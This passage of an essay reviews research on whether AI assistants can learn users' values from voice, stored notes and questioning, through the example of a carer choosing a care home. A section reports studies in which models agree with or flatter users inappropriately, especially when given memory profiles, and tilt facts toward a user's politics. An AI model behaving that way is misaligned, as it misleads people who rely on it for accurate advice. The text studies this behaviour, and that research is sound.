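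When the researchers simply asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four systems could usually tell. Instructions to pay attention to the voice had uneven effects. The strongest version, which also told systems not to rely on the words alone, led them to refer the frightened customer's transfer to other staff in 15 of 20 runs. The systems mentioned the crying caller's distress more often, but they still hung up in all but one run.

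In September 2026, Mangla tested 28 audio systems, not including GPT-Live, on 183 scenarios from fields such as banking and healthcare. Within each scenario the caller's words stay the same, but the system should respond differently depending on the sound. For instance, a caller in debt offers forty dollars and says it is all she has until Friday. If she is sobbing, the system should review her for hardship instead of taking the payment. When the sound indicated that a caller needed this kind of protection, the systems went ahead with the routine request 41 per cent of the time. A cascade that worked from a transcript did so 58 per cent of the time, so access to the sound made some difference.

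Mangla found that even when the four leading systems correctly identified the caller's state, they acted on the words alone in 52 per cent of quieter cases, such as confusion or resignation, compared with 6 per cent of cases of acute alarm, such as panic or gasping. A sigh before "okay" belongs with the quieter cases. On emotional calls, the same systems did much better than the cascade when their instructions stated the relevant rule, but no better when the rule was left unstated. An assistant's instructions are unlikely to include a rule for what to do when a daughter sighs about a care home.

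The 6 per cent figure covers only the best systems, and only feelings they had identified, so it need not conflict with the dispatcher who hung up on a crying caller. That caller also kept saying, over several turns, that everything was fine. Mangla compared loud and quiet feelings after seeing the data, and most of the voices were synthetic, so the exact percentages may not hold up. The finding that systems recognise more than they act on is better supported, because Bartelds and colleagues also found it with different systems and a different method.

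### Writing the tone down

A model that recognises a tone but doesn't act on it may do better if it writes down what it heard before deciding what to do. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a problem much like the woman's. Its opening example is a user whose "Okay, sounds good" is hesitant because an important need is still unmet.

One study uses 480 scenarios in which a simulated user wants something, such as a cheap flight, and has three needs she hasn't mentioned. She might need a nonstop flight and prefer a short journey in the daytime. The assistant can ask questions, recommend one of 11 options or confirm a choice, and it succeeds only if it ends with the option that suits her best. In one version of each scenario, a user who is offered a night flight says that she would rather travel during the day. In the other, she says only "That could work..." in a hesitant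 voice.

The table gives results for the hesitant version, averaged over two audio models.

| What the assistant had to go on | Success |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% |
| Audio | 15.9% |
| Transcript and audio | 15.1% |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgement of the voice | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the correct judgement | 40.5% |

The only information in the written judgement was whether the user's concern was resolved. In a separate test, the main audio model judged this correctly from the audio 85 per cent of the time. So the model could extract the information from the user's voice, but it hardly used that information in choosing what to do until it appeared as text.

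Only part of the improvement comes from the voice. In a smaller test with five text models, the success rate was 34.8 per cent without any judgement and 68.1 per cent with correct ones. When the researchers gave the models a label that always said "unresolved", whatever the user felt, the rate was 53.3 per cent. More than half of the improvement therefore came from a label that contained no information about the user but discouraged the models from settling too early. An assistant that never took a first "okay" as final could get much of the benefit without hearing the user. Liu and colleagues also note that they did not test a model that wrote down a judgement from the transcript alone, which would have shown how much the sound itself contributed.

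The two audio models did even better when the user said what she wanted, succeeding 52.3 per cent of the time from the transcript, and adding audio did not help. The speech was synthetic, and a person's hesitation may be harder to detect than hesitation generated by software. Both audio models were small and old by the standards of 2026.

A written record might also preserve tone between conversations. *VoiceLongMemEval* (Pahwa, Priye and Beedu, 2026) gives the example of a user who sighs and says flatly, "That was an okay restaurant", then weeks later asks the assistant how she felt about it. An assistant with only the transcript would tell her that she found it okay.

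The main test used text models and no sound. Eight models received past conversations, either as plain transcripts or with written notes on delivery, such as "quick and light, laughs mid-sentence", and then answered 316 questions about what the user had felt, preferred or intended. Accuracy was between 6 and 15 per cent with the transcripts alone and between 20 and 56 per cent with the notes. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, rising from 14.5 to 56.1 per cent.

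The scores without notes are so low partly because the researchers revised or discarded any question that a particular language model could answer from the transcript. The results therefore show that notes help when the words are not enough, but not how often that happens in ordinary conversation. Other models could sometimes work out the answers from the words. On a set of indirectly phrased questions, prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to consider how things were said raised its score from 17 to 56 per cent, even though it had only the transcript. Adding the notes raised the score to 63 per cent.

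Pahwa and colleagues also tried synthetic audio with two small audio models, which answered a little under a third of the questions correctly. They marked these answers more leniently, so this score can't be compared with the main results. They also didn't test whether any commercial assistant would store a user's tone.

The way a system records how a user spoke affects what a later model can infer about the user's values. Labels such as "disappointed" worked better than descriptions of the voice for direct questions about feelings, but worse for indirect questions about actions, preferences and intentions. If the woman's file read "agreed to the trial, slowly and after a sigh", a later model could reinterpret the sigh in light of her promise. "Agreed reluctantly" would keep only an interpretation of how she spoke, and "agreed" would leave out how she spoke altogether.

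### From a sigh to a value

Even with a perfect record of the sigh, the assistant would need three inferences to reach anything the woman values:

1. from the sound to a feeling, such as reluctance
2. from the feeling to what it is about, such as the trial stay
3. from what it is about to a value, such as keeping her promise

*The sound may not express the feeling.* A user may be sighing because she has been up since five. A cold or asthma could change her breathing, and some conditions change the whole voice. In *Listener Impressions of Speakers with Parkinson's Disease*, Jaywant and Pell (2010) found that listeners thought people with the disease sounded less happy, interested and friendly than healthy people of similar age. A system that made the same mistake could treat a user with Parkinson's as always reluctant.

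Laukka and Elfenbein (2021) combined 37 studies in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* and found that people recognised emotions in voices from other cultures more often than chance, but did better with voices from their own. A model trained mostly on some groups of speakers could also do worse with others. Comparing the woman with how she usually sounds, instead of with an average speaker, might help, but the company would then have to keep information about her voice.

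Bartelds and colleagues had voices with five different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. When they asked GPT Realtime 2 to name each accent, it was right in at most one of 15 runs for each speaker. It usually named the country in the passage, and sometimes cited pronunciation features that weren't in the recording as evidence. If an assistant tells the woman that it can hear hesitation in her voice, that claim may be equally unreliable.

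*The feeling may be about something else.* She could be reluctant about the trial, sad about her father's decline, irritated that the assistant has recommended the same home again, or reacting to a message she has just read from her brother. People work this out from what happened before the sigh. Miller and colleagues used conversations with a frustrated user to test whether models can do the same. Even when told to look for the point where the user's mood changed, the models chose the right reply only 48 to 55 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the median person was right 90 per cent of the time.

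On single sentences, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the median person. Some models also improved greatly when they could compare two versions of the same conversation in which the frustration started at different points; Gemini 3 Flash went from 53 to 79 per cent. But the woman sighs only once, and the assistant has no second version to compare. The test conversations used synthetic speech, but repeating the single-sentence test with human recordings produced a very similar pattern of successes and failures.

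*The feeling may not reveal a value.* Suppose she really is reluctant about the trial. She may think it breaks her promise, worry about the cost, or wrongly believe that her father could never come home again. Her tone could be the same in each case. A feeling can also conflict with someone's values, as when she is relieved at the thought of free evenings and ashamed of the relief. In a family where daughters don't openly disagree, she might say "okay" out of respect and sigh because she has no intention of going ahead with the trial.

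A long inference can be unreliable even if each step looks reasonable, because the errors compound. As an invented example, suppose a system identifies the feeling correctly 80 per cent of the time. When it does, it is right about the cause 60 per cent of the time, and when it is right about both, it names the right value half the time. It would get the whole chain right only 24 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5).

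The first step alone can mislead if most people mean what they say. Suppose that one "okay" in five hides a doubt, and that a system classifies both sincere and doubtful replies correctly 85 per cent of the time. Out of 100 replies, it would flag 17 of the 20 doubtful ones and wrongly flag 12 of the 80 sincere ones, so about four in ten of its warnings would be false. That is accurate enough for asking whether anything about the trial bothers her, since a needless question takes her only a few seconds to answer, but not for recording that she objects. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend that assistants use such signs to ask for clarification and not to override what a user has said.

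### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats inferring emotion from a person's voice differently from inferring it from text. It defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the voice. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, written text is not biometric data. A company could therefore use software to infer sadness from the woman's typed messages without falling under these rules, but the rules could apply if the software inferred it from her voice.

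Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings it allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, with duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postpone them to December 2027. A separate duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them has applied since August 2026.

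The ban would not cover the woman's conversations at home. It might apply if her employer provided the assistant and the assistant inferred from her voice at work that she was sad. Under the Act's preamble, physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions. Detecting an obvious expression, such as a whisper or a raised voice, does not count either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A note that she sighed would therefore probably fall outside the definition, but a note that her voice showed sadness could meet it. It is less clear whether a general assistant meets the definition at all, because the definition depends on the system's purpose, and a voice model may respond to tone even if no one designed it to identify emotions.

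According to the preamble, this caution is justified because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person expresses them differently at different times. Typed text has the same problem, since "I'm fine" can mean several things. But people have less control over how they sound than over what they type.

### More evidence or another kind of knowing

Speech mainly helps an assistant know the woman's values by providing more evidence. This evidence is most useful when her words are ambiguous, but it usually shows that something is unsettled without showing what. The sentence "I'd be breaking my promise", whether spoken or typed, would reveal much more about her values than the sigh does.

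A voice may still convey something that a list of facts leaves out, as Benton allows. Over several weeks, an attentive assistant could learn how this woman sounds when she has made up her mind and when she only wants to stop talking. That would be closer to a friend's skill than to a recorded fact, but, as with Farkas's secret policeman, it wouldn't by itself amount to knowing her personally.

Speech changes listening more than it changes knowing. A person who is thinking aloud needs the listener to wait, and full-duplex systems do this better than turn-based ones. She may also want the listener to respond to what she can't quite say. If a system hears her sigh, records that she is reluctant and moves on to the booking, it has gained information that she didn't mean to give and may not know it has. If it asks whether something about the trial is worrying her, she can explain the sigh herself,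 whether she is only tired or is worried about the promise.

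## What ethical dialogue requires from the system

An ethical dialogue is a conversation meant to help someone work out what they should do or what matters to them. The woman's chats about her father became one when she stopped asking about fees and began asking whether she would be breaking her promise. Philosophers have proposed several ways for a system to help with such questions, each requiring different amounts of knowledge and listening.

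### Adviser, questioner and predictor

In "The Artificial Moral Advisor" (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu start from the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, has no stake in the outcome and never contradicts himself. An ideal observer would give everyone the same verdict, but their artificial adviser works out what the user's own moral principles imply, with more information and less bias than she could alone. If the woman tells it that her father's independence matters more to her than the cost, it compares the homes on that basis.

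The adviser has to know which values the user holds, how she ranks them and what she means by them. It could collect the answers she already has through a form, without listening to her. But she has not settled how much of her father's safety she would give up for his independence, so either she would have to invent a figure or the adviser would supply one.

The adviser's recommendations must also depend on what it knows. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tests this in medical advice from four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each case ended with either a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life, or a note that the patient had stated no preference. Each model rated how aggressive its recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. It also reported whether it had acknowledged the patient's values and, separately, whether they had influenced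 the recommendation. The ratings are better evidence than these reports, because an adviser can open with "since his independence matters to you" and still rank the homes as it would for anyone.

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement" (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that an adviser leaves its user passive if it takes her values and returns a verdict, because she never has to examine either. They propose an assistant that would ask for her reasons, point out contradictions, supply facts and leave the decision to her.

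Like the volunteer on the carers' helpline, this questioner can start knowing almost nothing about the woman. It needs general knowledge about care homes and about how arguments go wrong. It also has to listen, at least in the sense of attending to and understanding her, because a good second question depends on her answer to the first. Its choice of questions still steers her thinking, so it isn't neutral.

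A preference predictor estimates the wishes of someone who can no longer state them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a woman of 26 in a persistent vegetative state. Her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would have wanted artificial feeding to continue. An older proposal would predict S's wishes from surveys of people of similar age and background. Earp and colleagues would train a language model on material from S herself, such as emails, medical records and any questionnaires she answered while well. The model would predict which treatment she would have chosen, how far she would have wanted her family to decide, and how sure she would have been.

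The predictor needs to know more about a person than the other two systems do, and it can't listen to her. Any listening took place earlier, when a doctor or relative talked to her. Some critics argue that a machine therefore cannot respect a patient's autonomy, because it does not appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If S had told her husband last month what she wanted and he reported it correctly, few people would complain that he didn't understand her reasons.

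That reply works when the patient has said what she wants. It is weaker when she never discussed the situation, because someone then has to extend her reasons to a new case. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, doubt that a predictor needs to understand those reasons even then, but add that it could cite evidence for people to judge. In their example, it finds an old email in which a man called John says he would never want to be kept alive like his friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. John's family could then consider whether he meant it or was mainly comforting his friend. The family would also need a way to check that the email had shaped the prediction.

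Earp and colleagues had not finished a prototype when they wrote this in April 2026. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a simpler system, built with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its developers trained one model on demographic facts, one on information that medical records usually contain, and one on richer details about each person's preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation better than that person's partner did. Their accuracy reached 70.6 per cent at most, about the level that earlier reviews found for relatives.

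The Swiss result is encouraging, but it concerns a single yes-or-no choice, and the models learned from survey answers rather than from anyone's own writing. As with relatives' predictions, the figure also has to be compared with the score from always guessing the more common answer.

The woman's father can still speak for himself, so nobody needs to predict his wishes yet. If he lost that ability, her assistant would predict them poorly, because it knows him almost entirely through her.

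### One question, two replies

Suppose it is October. The home nearer to the woman's house has a room free from Monday, but it now locks its front door at eight in the evening. She asks the assistant whether to take the room for the trial month. The assistant's notes contain the line "values her father's independence", which it wrote in May after she turned down another home for locking its door.

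In one version, the assistant applies the note and replies that she should decline the room because her father's independence matters to her. It offers to look for other homes and for a carer to visit in the meantime. She thanks it and closes the laptop.

In the other version, the assistant reminds her that she turned down a home in May over a locked door, and asks whether she still feels the same and whether she now sees any reason to accept one. She starts to type "yes, the same". Then she writes that her father walked out at two in the morning on Tuesday and a neighbour found him at the bus stop. She has hardly slept since, but she still hates the idea of that door. The assistant asks what she hates about it. She answers that she may mind the lock less than everyone arranging his life without asking him, as her brother did when he hired the carer. The assistant suggests asking the home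 how residents go out after eight. It also asks what her father thinks of the room, but she hasn't told him about it.

The first reply is quick, states its premise so that she can dispute it, and follows what she decided in May. If nothing had happened on Tuesday, it would have been the better reply, since the other one would have made her defend a settled decision again at the end of a long day.

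But it could not take Tuesday into account, because she had not mentioned it. *Independence* was also too vague. It could mean that her father can open the front door at night or that he has a say in where he lives, and nothing in the note showed which she meant. By asking, the assistant learned about Tuesday and understood more exactly what she valued.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research on end-of-life care in which most patients' preferences stayed stable but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. Values are probably steadier than these preferences, but someone can keep the same values and still reach a different decision when her father starts to wander at night.

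Asking takes time and can also influence the answer. The woman ends the second conversation without an answer, and the home has asked for one by Monday. Asking what pulls the other way implies that something does, so a person with no doubts might go looking for one. Listeners can also change what speakers think, so the assistant may have helped to form the view that her father should have a say. That does no harm if she still holds the view next week, but the software should date it to this conversation, not to the spring.

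### What happened when a chatbot asked for reasons

*Why don't you do what you said you would?* (Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, led from Delft University of Technology, that compared ways for a support program to ask people why they depart from their own plans. The researchers wanted to know which questions would help correct the program's user model, which is its record of these reasons. For example, if someone who is cutting down on sugar puts sweets in her online basket, the program might attribute this to weakness when she is buying them for her birthday party.

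Their 234 online participants each told a chatbot about one health goal and three situations in which they might fail to keep to it. The chatbot picked one of the situations at random and asked about it in one of three styles, to which the researchers had assigned participants by chance:

- *exploratory*: four open questions, about what influenced the choice, why that was important, what feeling it gave them, and why
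- *focused*: three open questions, about the people involved, the circumstances and the participant's personal values, with a definition of each
- *structured choice*: the same three questions, with lists of answers to choose from

The chatbot then put the answers into a short recap, and participants rated the recap, the conversation and their own feelings.

| Average rating | Exploratory | Focused | Structured choice |
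|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the recap (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Completeness of the recap (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Quality of the conversation (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Pride in one's own efforts (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Guilt (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |

The differences between the styles were modest. People who chose from lists found the recap less complete than people who answered the focused questions. People who answered the exploratory questions liked the conversation less and felt less proud than the focused group. The styles did not differ reliably in accuracy or in how much guilt and shame people felt. Guilt and shame depended on how prone to shame people were in general.

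Chen and colleagues suggest that an open "why" can sound like a demand for justification, which might explain the loss of pride. Ratings of the conversation also differed by education: participants with a degree gave the lowest rating after exploratory questions (4.02), while those who had only finished high school gave it after focused questions (4.25), perhaps because terms such as "contextual aspects" put them off. The high-school groups had only 17 to 30 people each.

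The answers themselves are more informative about values. When the chatbot asked directly which personal values had contributed to the choice, 51 per cent of answers contained something new, and 30 per cent of those mentioned a value, so only about 15 per cent of participants named a new value. The exploratory question "Why is it important to you?" drew a new value from almost as many, about 14 per cent, without using the word "value" (62 per cent of answers contained something new, and 23 per cent of those mentioned a value). By the fourth exploratory question, only 27 per cent of answers contained anything new.

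It therefore seems worth asking one plain question about importance, but not a long series of them. Chen and colleagues propose that the system offer some options and then let users answer in their own words. They also recommend neutral phrasing.

Their chatbot followed a script, so it could not respond to anything unexpected, such as a father at a bus stop. The participants discussed situations they thought might arise, and the researchers did not test whether a program with the corrected information would give better support. A language model can ask about the woman's own words from May, which may feel less like an interrogation than a general "why" would, but this experiment did not include such questions.

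### Whether a chatbot has any business asking

When a friend asks the woman why she hasn't told her father about the room, she may feel she owes the friend an explanation. It would be odd to owe one to software. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) build an argument on this oddity, using the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of respect.

In Darwall's example, a man is standing on your foot. You don't need to persuade him that the world would contain less pain if he moved, or appeal to his affection for you. You can simply demand that he get off, because you have the authority to make that demand and he has the capacity to recognise it. By making it, you also treat him as someone who could make the same demand of you. The argument then runs as follows:

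1. To treat something as entitled to make moral claims on you is to grant it authority over you.
2. Granting this authority is compatible with self-respect only if the other party can recognise the same authority in you.
3. Current chatbots have no moral attitudes, so they cannot recognise anyone's authority.
4. A person who treats a chatbot as a moral equal therefore lowers herself and fails in self-respect.

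Van der Rijt and colleagues compare chatbots to Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make a consul. Having to heed the horse's "advice" would have humiliated the senators, even though the horse would have done nothing wrong. Chatbots are worse in one respect, because their apologies, thanks and expressions of sympathy can make users think the chatbot respects them, whereas nobody would think that of Incitatus.

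Van der Rijt and colleagues mainly criticize the way people treat chatbots, and the companies that encourage or pressure people to treat them that way. They raise the idea that a chatbot might claim a standing it lacks only in a footnote, about a helpdesk program that tells a customer who wants a human to try talking to the program first. On one reading, they write, the program is insisting on a justification, and so claiming a status it doesn't have.

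They do not object to every use. Someone who asks for a weather forecast or a corrected sentence gives a command, as she would to a cash machine. Asking for a weekly schedule that doesn't "neglect" her family is different, because someone has to judge what neglect is. A human adviser recognises the other person's needs and can deserve blame for bad advice, so asking a system for advice is more serious still, and companion chatbots are the extreme case.

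Both replies to the woman do poorly by this standard. In the first, the assistant gives her advice in its own name. In the second, it asks her to explain herself, much as the helpdesk program did. The predictor does best because it reports on a patient to other people and doesn't address the patient.

One reply to the argument is that a person can take a question seriously without submitting to whoever asks it. A workbook for carers might contain the question "What would you regret?", and the woman could spend an evening on it without granting the workbook any authority. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept something similar for advice, since they see little wrong with a chatbot that works as an impersonal list of tips. But they think people find it hard to treat something that writes "I" as impersonal, and that a design which tempts them to do otherwise is objectionable even if they resist.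 That is a fair worry about design, but it doesn't show that a user who answers a chatbot's question has debased herself.

Being polite to something doesn't seem to grant it authority either. People say "please" to dogs and talk politely to babies, who cannot return their respect in the required sense. The argument is stronger when a user begins to defer to the assistant. If the woman apologised to it for ignoring its advice, or hid the trial stay from it because she feared its disapproval, she would be granting it a kind of authority that it could not grant her.

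The third step depends on whether language models have attitudes, which is still disputed. Van der Rijt and colleagues rely on what they call the dominant view, that current models have none. The argument would not apply to a later system that did have moral attitudes.

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) had already taken a nearly opposite approach in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, arguing that how a user feels treated matters morally in itself, whatever the system can or can't intend. People have felt shamed by self-checkout machines even though they knew neither the machine nor its designer meant offence. A fitness app's message, "You took 0 steps today! Well done!", can hurt in the same way. On this view, people will respond socially to conversational systems whether or not they should, so developers have a duty to make those systems support users'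 sense of being autonomous, competent and valued.

The two positions can both be partly right, but they favor different designs. A more considerate assistant hurts fewer people but is easier to mistake for an equal. Van der Rijt and colleagues don't think good effects can outweigh this problem. They say that even if a companion chatbot relieves a user's loneliness, she is still putting her interests above her dignity, which is a failure of self-respect. Few people would apply such a strict rule to a lonely user, and someone who weighs dignity against welfare need not accept it.

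Their argument is a better reason to restrict how a chatbot speaks than to forbid it to ask questions. A chatbot that tells the woman "You owe your father an answer" is claiming the moral standing to say what she owes. If it says "You turned down a home over this in May. Does it still matter to you?", it gives her a fact and a question, and she can ignore both.

### When knowing the user leads to agreeing with her

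An assistant with notes about the woman could also use them to tell her what she wants to hear. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving accurate information or good advice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured how sycophancy changes when a model has information about a real user.

For about two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used the researchers' chatbot as they normally would use one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal stories adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster behaved badly in all ten. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it suggested no fault in the user.

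The models answered with no context, with a student's whole chat history, or with a short memory profile that software had condensed from that history. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
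| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In the first three models, a summary of the student had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. This may be partly because the summary came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Some models also became more agreeable when the added text was unrelated to the student. Llama's rate rose by 15 points after unrelated conversations.

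Jain and colleagues had two of the models describe each student's personality, and the students rated how accurate the descriptions were. These ratings did not predict how often the model took the student's side. Having a profile of the student seems to have mattered more than how well the model understood them.

The results were different when the same two models explained policies on political topics such as immigration and taxes. Students rated how close each explanation was to their own views on a four-point scale. Chat history alone made no significant difference. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were between a quarter and half a point closer to the student's views than when it had inferred nothing. What the model had inferred about the student affected how it presented the subject, and the student might not have noticed.

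The participants were students, the models are no longer the newest, and commercial memory systems may work differently from the simple one in the experiment. GPT 5.1 also shows that a profile doesn't have to make a model more agreeable.

Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only *inappropriate agreement*, in which a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting or qualifying. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement from a model, each for a particular fictional user, and labelled the claims in them. Across 14 models, putting the matching user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation full of personal detail also raised it, even when that conversation belonged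 to a different fictional user, while long analytical text lowered it slightly.

This increase is much smaller than the largest that Jain and colleagues found. The two measures differ too much to compare directly, since one counts replies that find no fault with someone who behaved badly and the other covers many kinds of claim. But both results show an increase, and the newer one covers more models.

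In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the harm summaries do. They tested three memory systems with conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. Sycophancy was up to 40 per cent higher when models used the memory systems than when they could read the original conversations. The main cause appeared to be that the systems saved snippets of what the user had said and dropped the context that corrected it.

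The woman once believed that her father could never leave a care home after moving in. Suppose the assistant explained that he could, and she accepted this. If the software saved only her side of that exchange, a new chat might begin with the note "worried that father will be trapped in a home", and the assistant might base its advice on a fear she no longer has. *PersistBench* (2026) identifies other stored details that can lead a model to agree with the user, such as the user's self-image or claimed expertise. A note that she is a devoted daughter, or that she used to be a nurse, could make the assistant slower to question her. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds exaggerated claims about values to these details, such as a remark that no decent daughter would even look at a care home.

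Developers can also make a model more agreeable by trying to make it more caring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic replies, among them empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with scoring rules that either emphasised or suppressed one of these values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasising rules agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose the values because they might produce it.

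Human ratings are a less consistent cause of validating replies than people often assume. In three large collections of human judgements comparing pairs of replies, the preferred reply was somewhat more validating on average, but most often the two were equally validating. For false claims about morals or relationships, voters on one public website clearly favoured validation, while annotators recruited from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable reply.

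### Agreeing without listening

A system can agree with someone after taking in only her conclusion. Suppose the woman asks, "Was I wrong not to tell my brother about the room?" An assistant whose notes describe her as conscientious and overworked could answer that she was only protecting her father, but it could give the same answer to any conscientious, overworked person.

If the assistant had listened, it would have picked up why she kept quiet. She had mentioned in passing a week earlier that she was afraid her brother would ring the home himself and settle everything. The assistant could show that it understood this and still tell her that he ought to have heard about the room from her. She might like that reply less, and people tend to mistake disagreement for bad listening, so a company that relied on users' ratings could end up training its product not to give the better reply.

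Her values should influence the assistant's advice but not the facts it gives her. It has good reason to rank the homes differently for her than for her brother, but it should tell them both the same thing about how likely another fall is and whether their father may leave when he likes. Jain and colleagues suggest that a model could detect its own sycophancy by comparing its reply with one it generates without any information about the user. If the woman's notes change the ranking of the homes, the system is probably doing its job, but if they change its estimate of the risk of a fall without adding any facts about her father's health, it is telling her what she wants to hear.

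This check has a limit, because questions about whether she acted well are neither purely factual nor purely matters of preference. Her circumstances may excuse her silence, and if they do, the reply *should* change once the assistant knows about them. The comparison can show that her notes changed the reply, but someone still has to judge whether the change was good.

### Four rules and how well they hold up

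People who design or use these systems could draw four simple rules from this: to mark each value as stated or inferred, to ask before applying it, to let the user correct it, and not to claim an understanding the system lacks. The experiments partly support all four, but they also show where each would fail if followed mechanically.

The line "values her father's independence" would be less confusing if the system marked it as stated or inferred. A better entry would record that she turned down a home in May because it locked its door at eight, and that she was angry when her brother hired a carer without asking. It would then list her concern for her father's independence as the software's inference from these events, which she has not confirmed. If a subject has never come up, the entry should note that instead of treating her silence as indifference.

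Labeling a value as stated or guessed is not enough. The woman did say that her father had always run his own life, but she never said whether she admired that. The surrounding words matter too, because Bensal and colleagues traced much of the trouble to notes that kept a user's claim and lost the correction. The label also does not stop a model from flattering her, since it could agree as readily with a value she stated as with one it guessed. Keeping her own words also means storing more private material about her and her family, which some users would refuse.

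Asking before applying a value is sensible only when the answer could change the advice. The assistant doesn't need to check whether she still cares about her father before it looks up visiting hours. It should ask when the note is old, when it rests on an inference, or when a mistake would be hard to undo. A month in the wrong home could be hard on a frail man. The results from Chen and colleagues support asking one or two neutral questions rather than a series of "whys". The question should also let her say what she values rather than tell her, as in "What would make this room right or wrong for him?"

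The right to correct a note is necessary, but it leaves much of the work to the user. The choice-blindness experiment showed that people easily miss changes to their own answers, so users would miss many errors when reviewing notes. Earp and colleagues welcome a proposal in which a predictor could draft a patient's instructions for future treatment while she is still well, and she could then edit them. This would give her a say that S never had. But a fluent draft in her own style might persuade her that she holds views she has never considered, much as a participant in the study by Yun and colleagues began to side with the model's explanation over his own rating.

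Showing her a blank form before the draft would be safer than showing the draft alone, because she would first have to write something in her own words. Jain and colleagues recommend that chatbots display the memory profile, show which details influenced a reply, and let users turn personalisation down. Corrections also have to be made in every copy. If she deletes the line about independence but the software keeps the conversations it came from, a later summary could bring it back.

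The last rule also has a drawback. People feel less heard when they know that a reply came from a machine, so an assistant that is honest about being one may comfort the woman less. Hiding it would be worse, because false intimacy makes "weaponized empathy" possible. Earp and colleagues add a more ordinary danger, that language models can sound equally confident whether or not the evidence is good. They want a predictor to state how confident it is, so that doctors and relatives don't give its predictions too much weight.

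The rule shouldn't require the assistant to deny that it understands anything, since that denial would also go beyond the evidence. The assistant can avoid both claiming and denying understanding by saying only what it can support. "I know exactly how you feel" implies an experience that nobody has shown it to have. "You've mentioned the promise in four of our conversations, and I'm not sure whether you think this home would break it" shows her the assistant's evidence, and she can answer or correct it.
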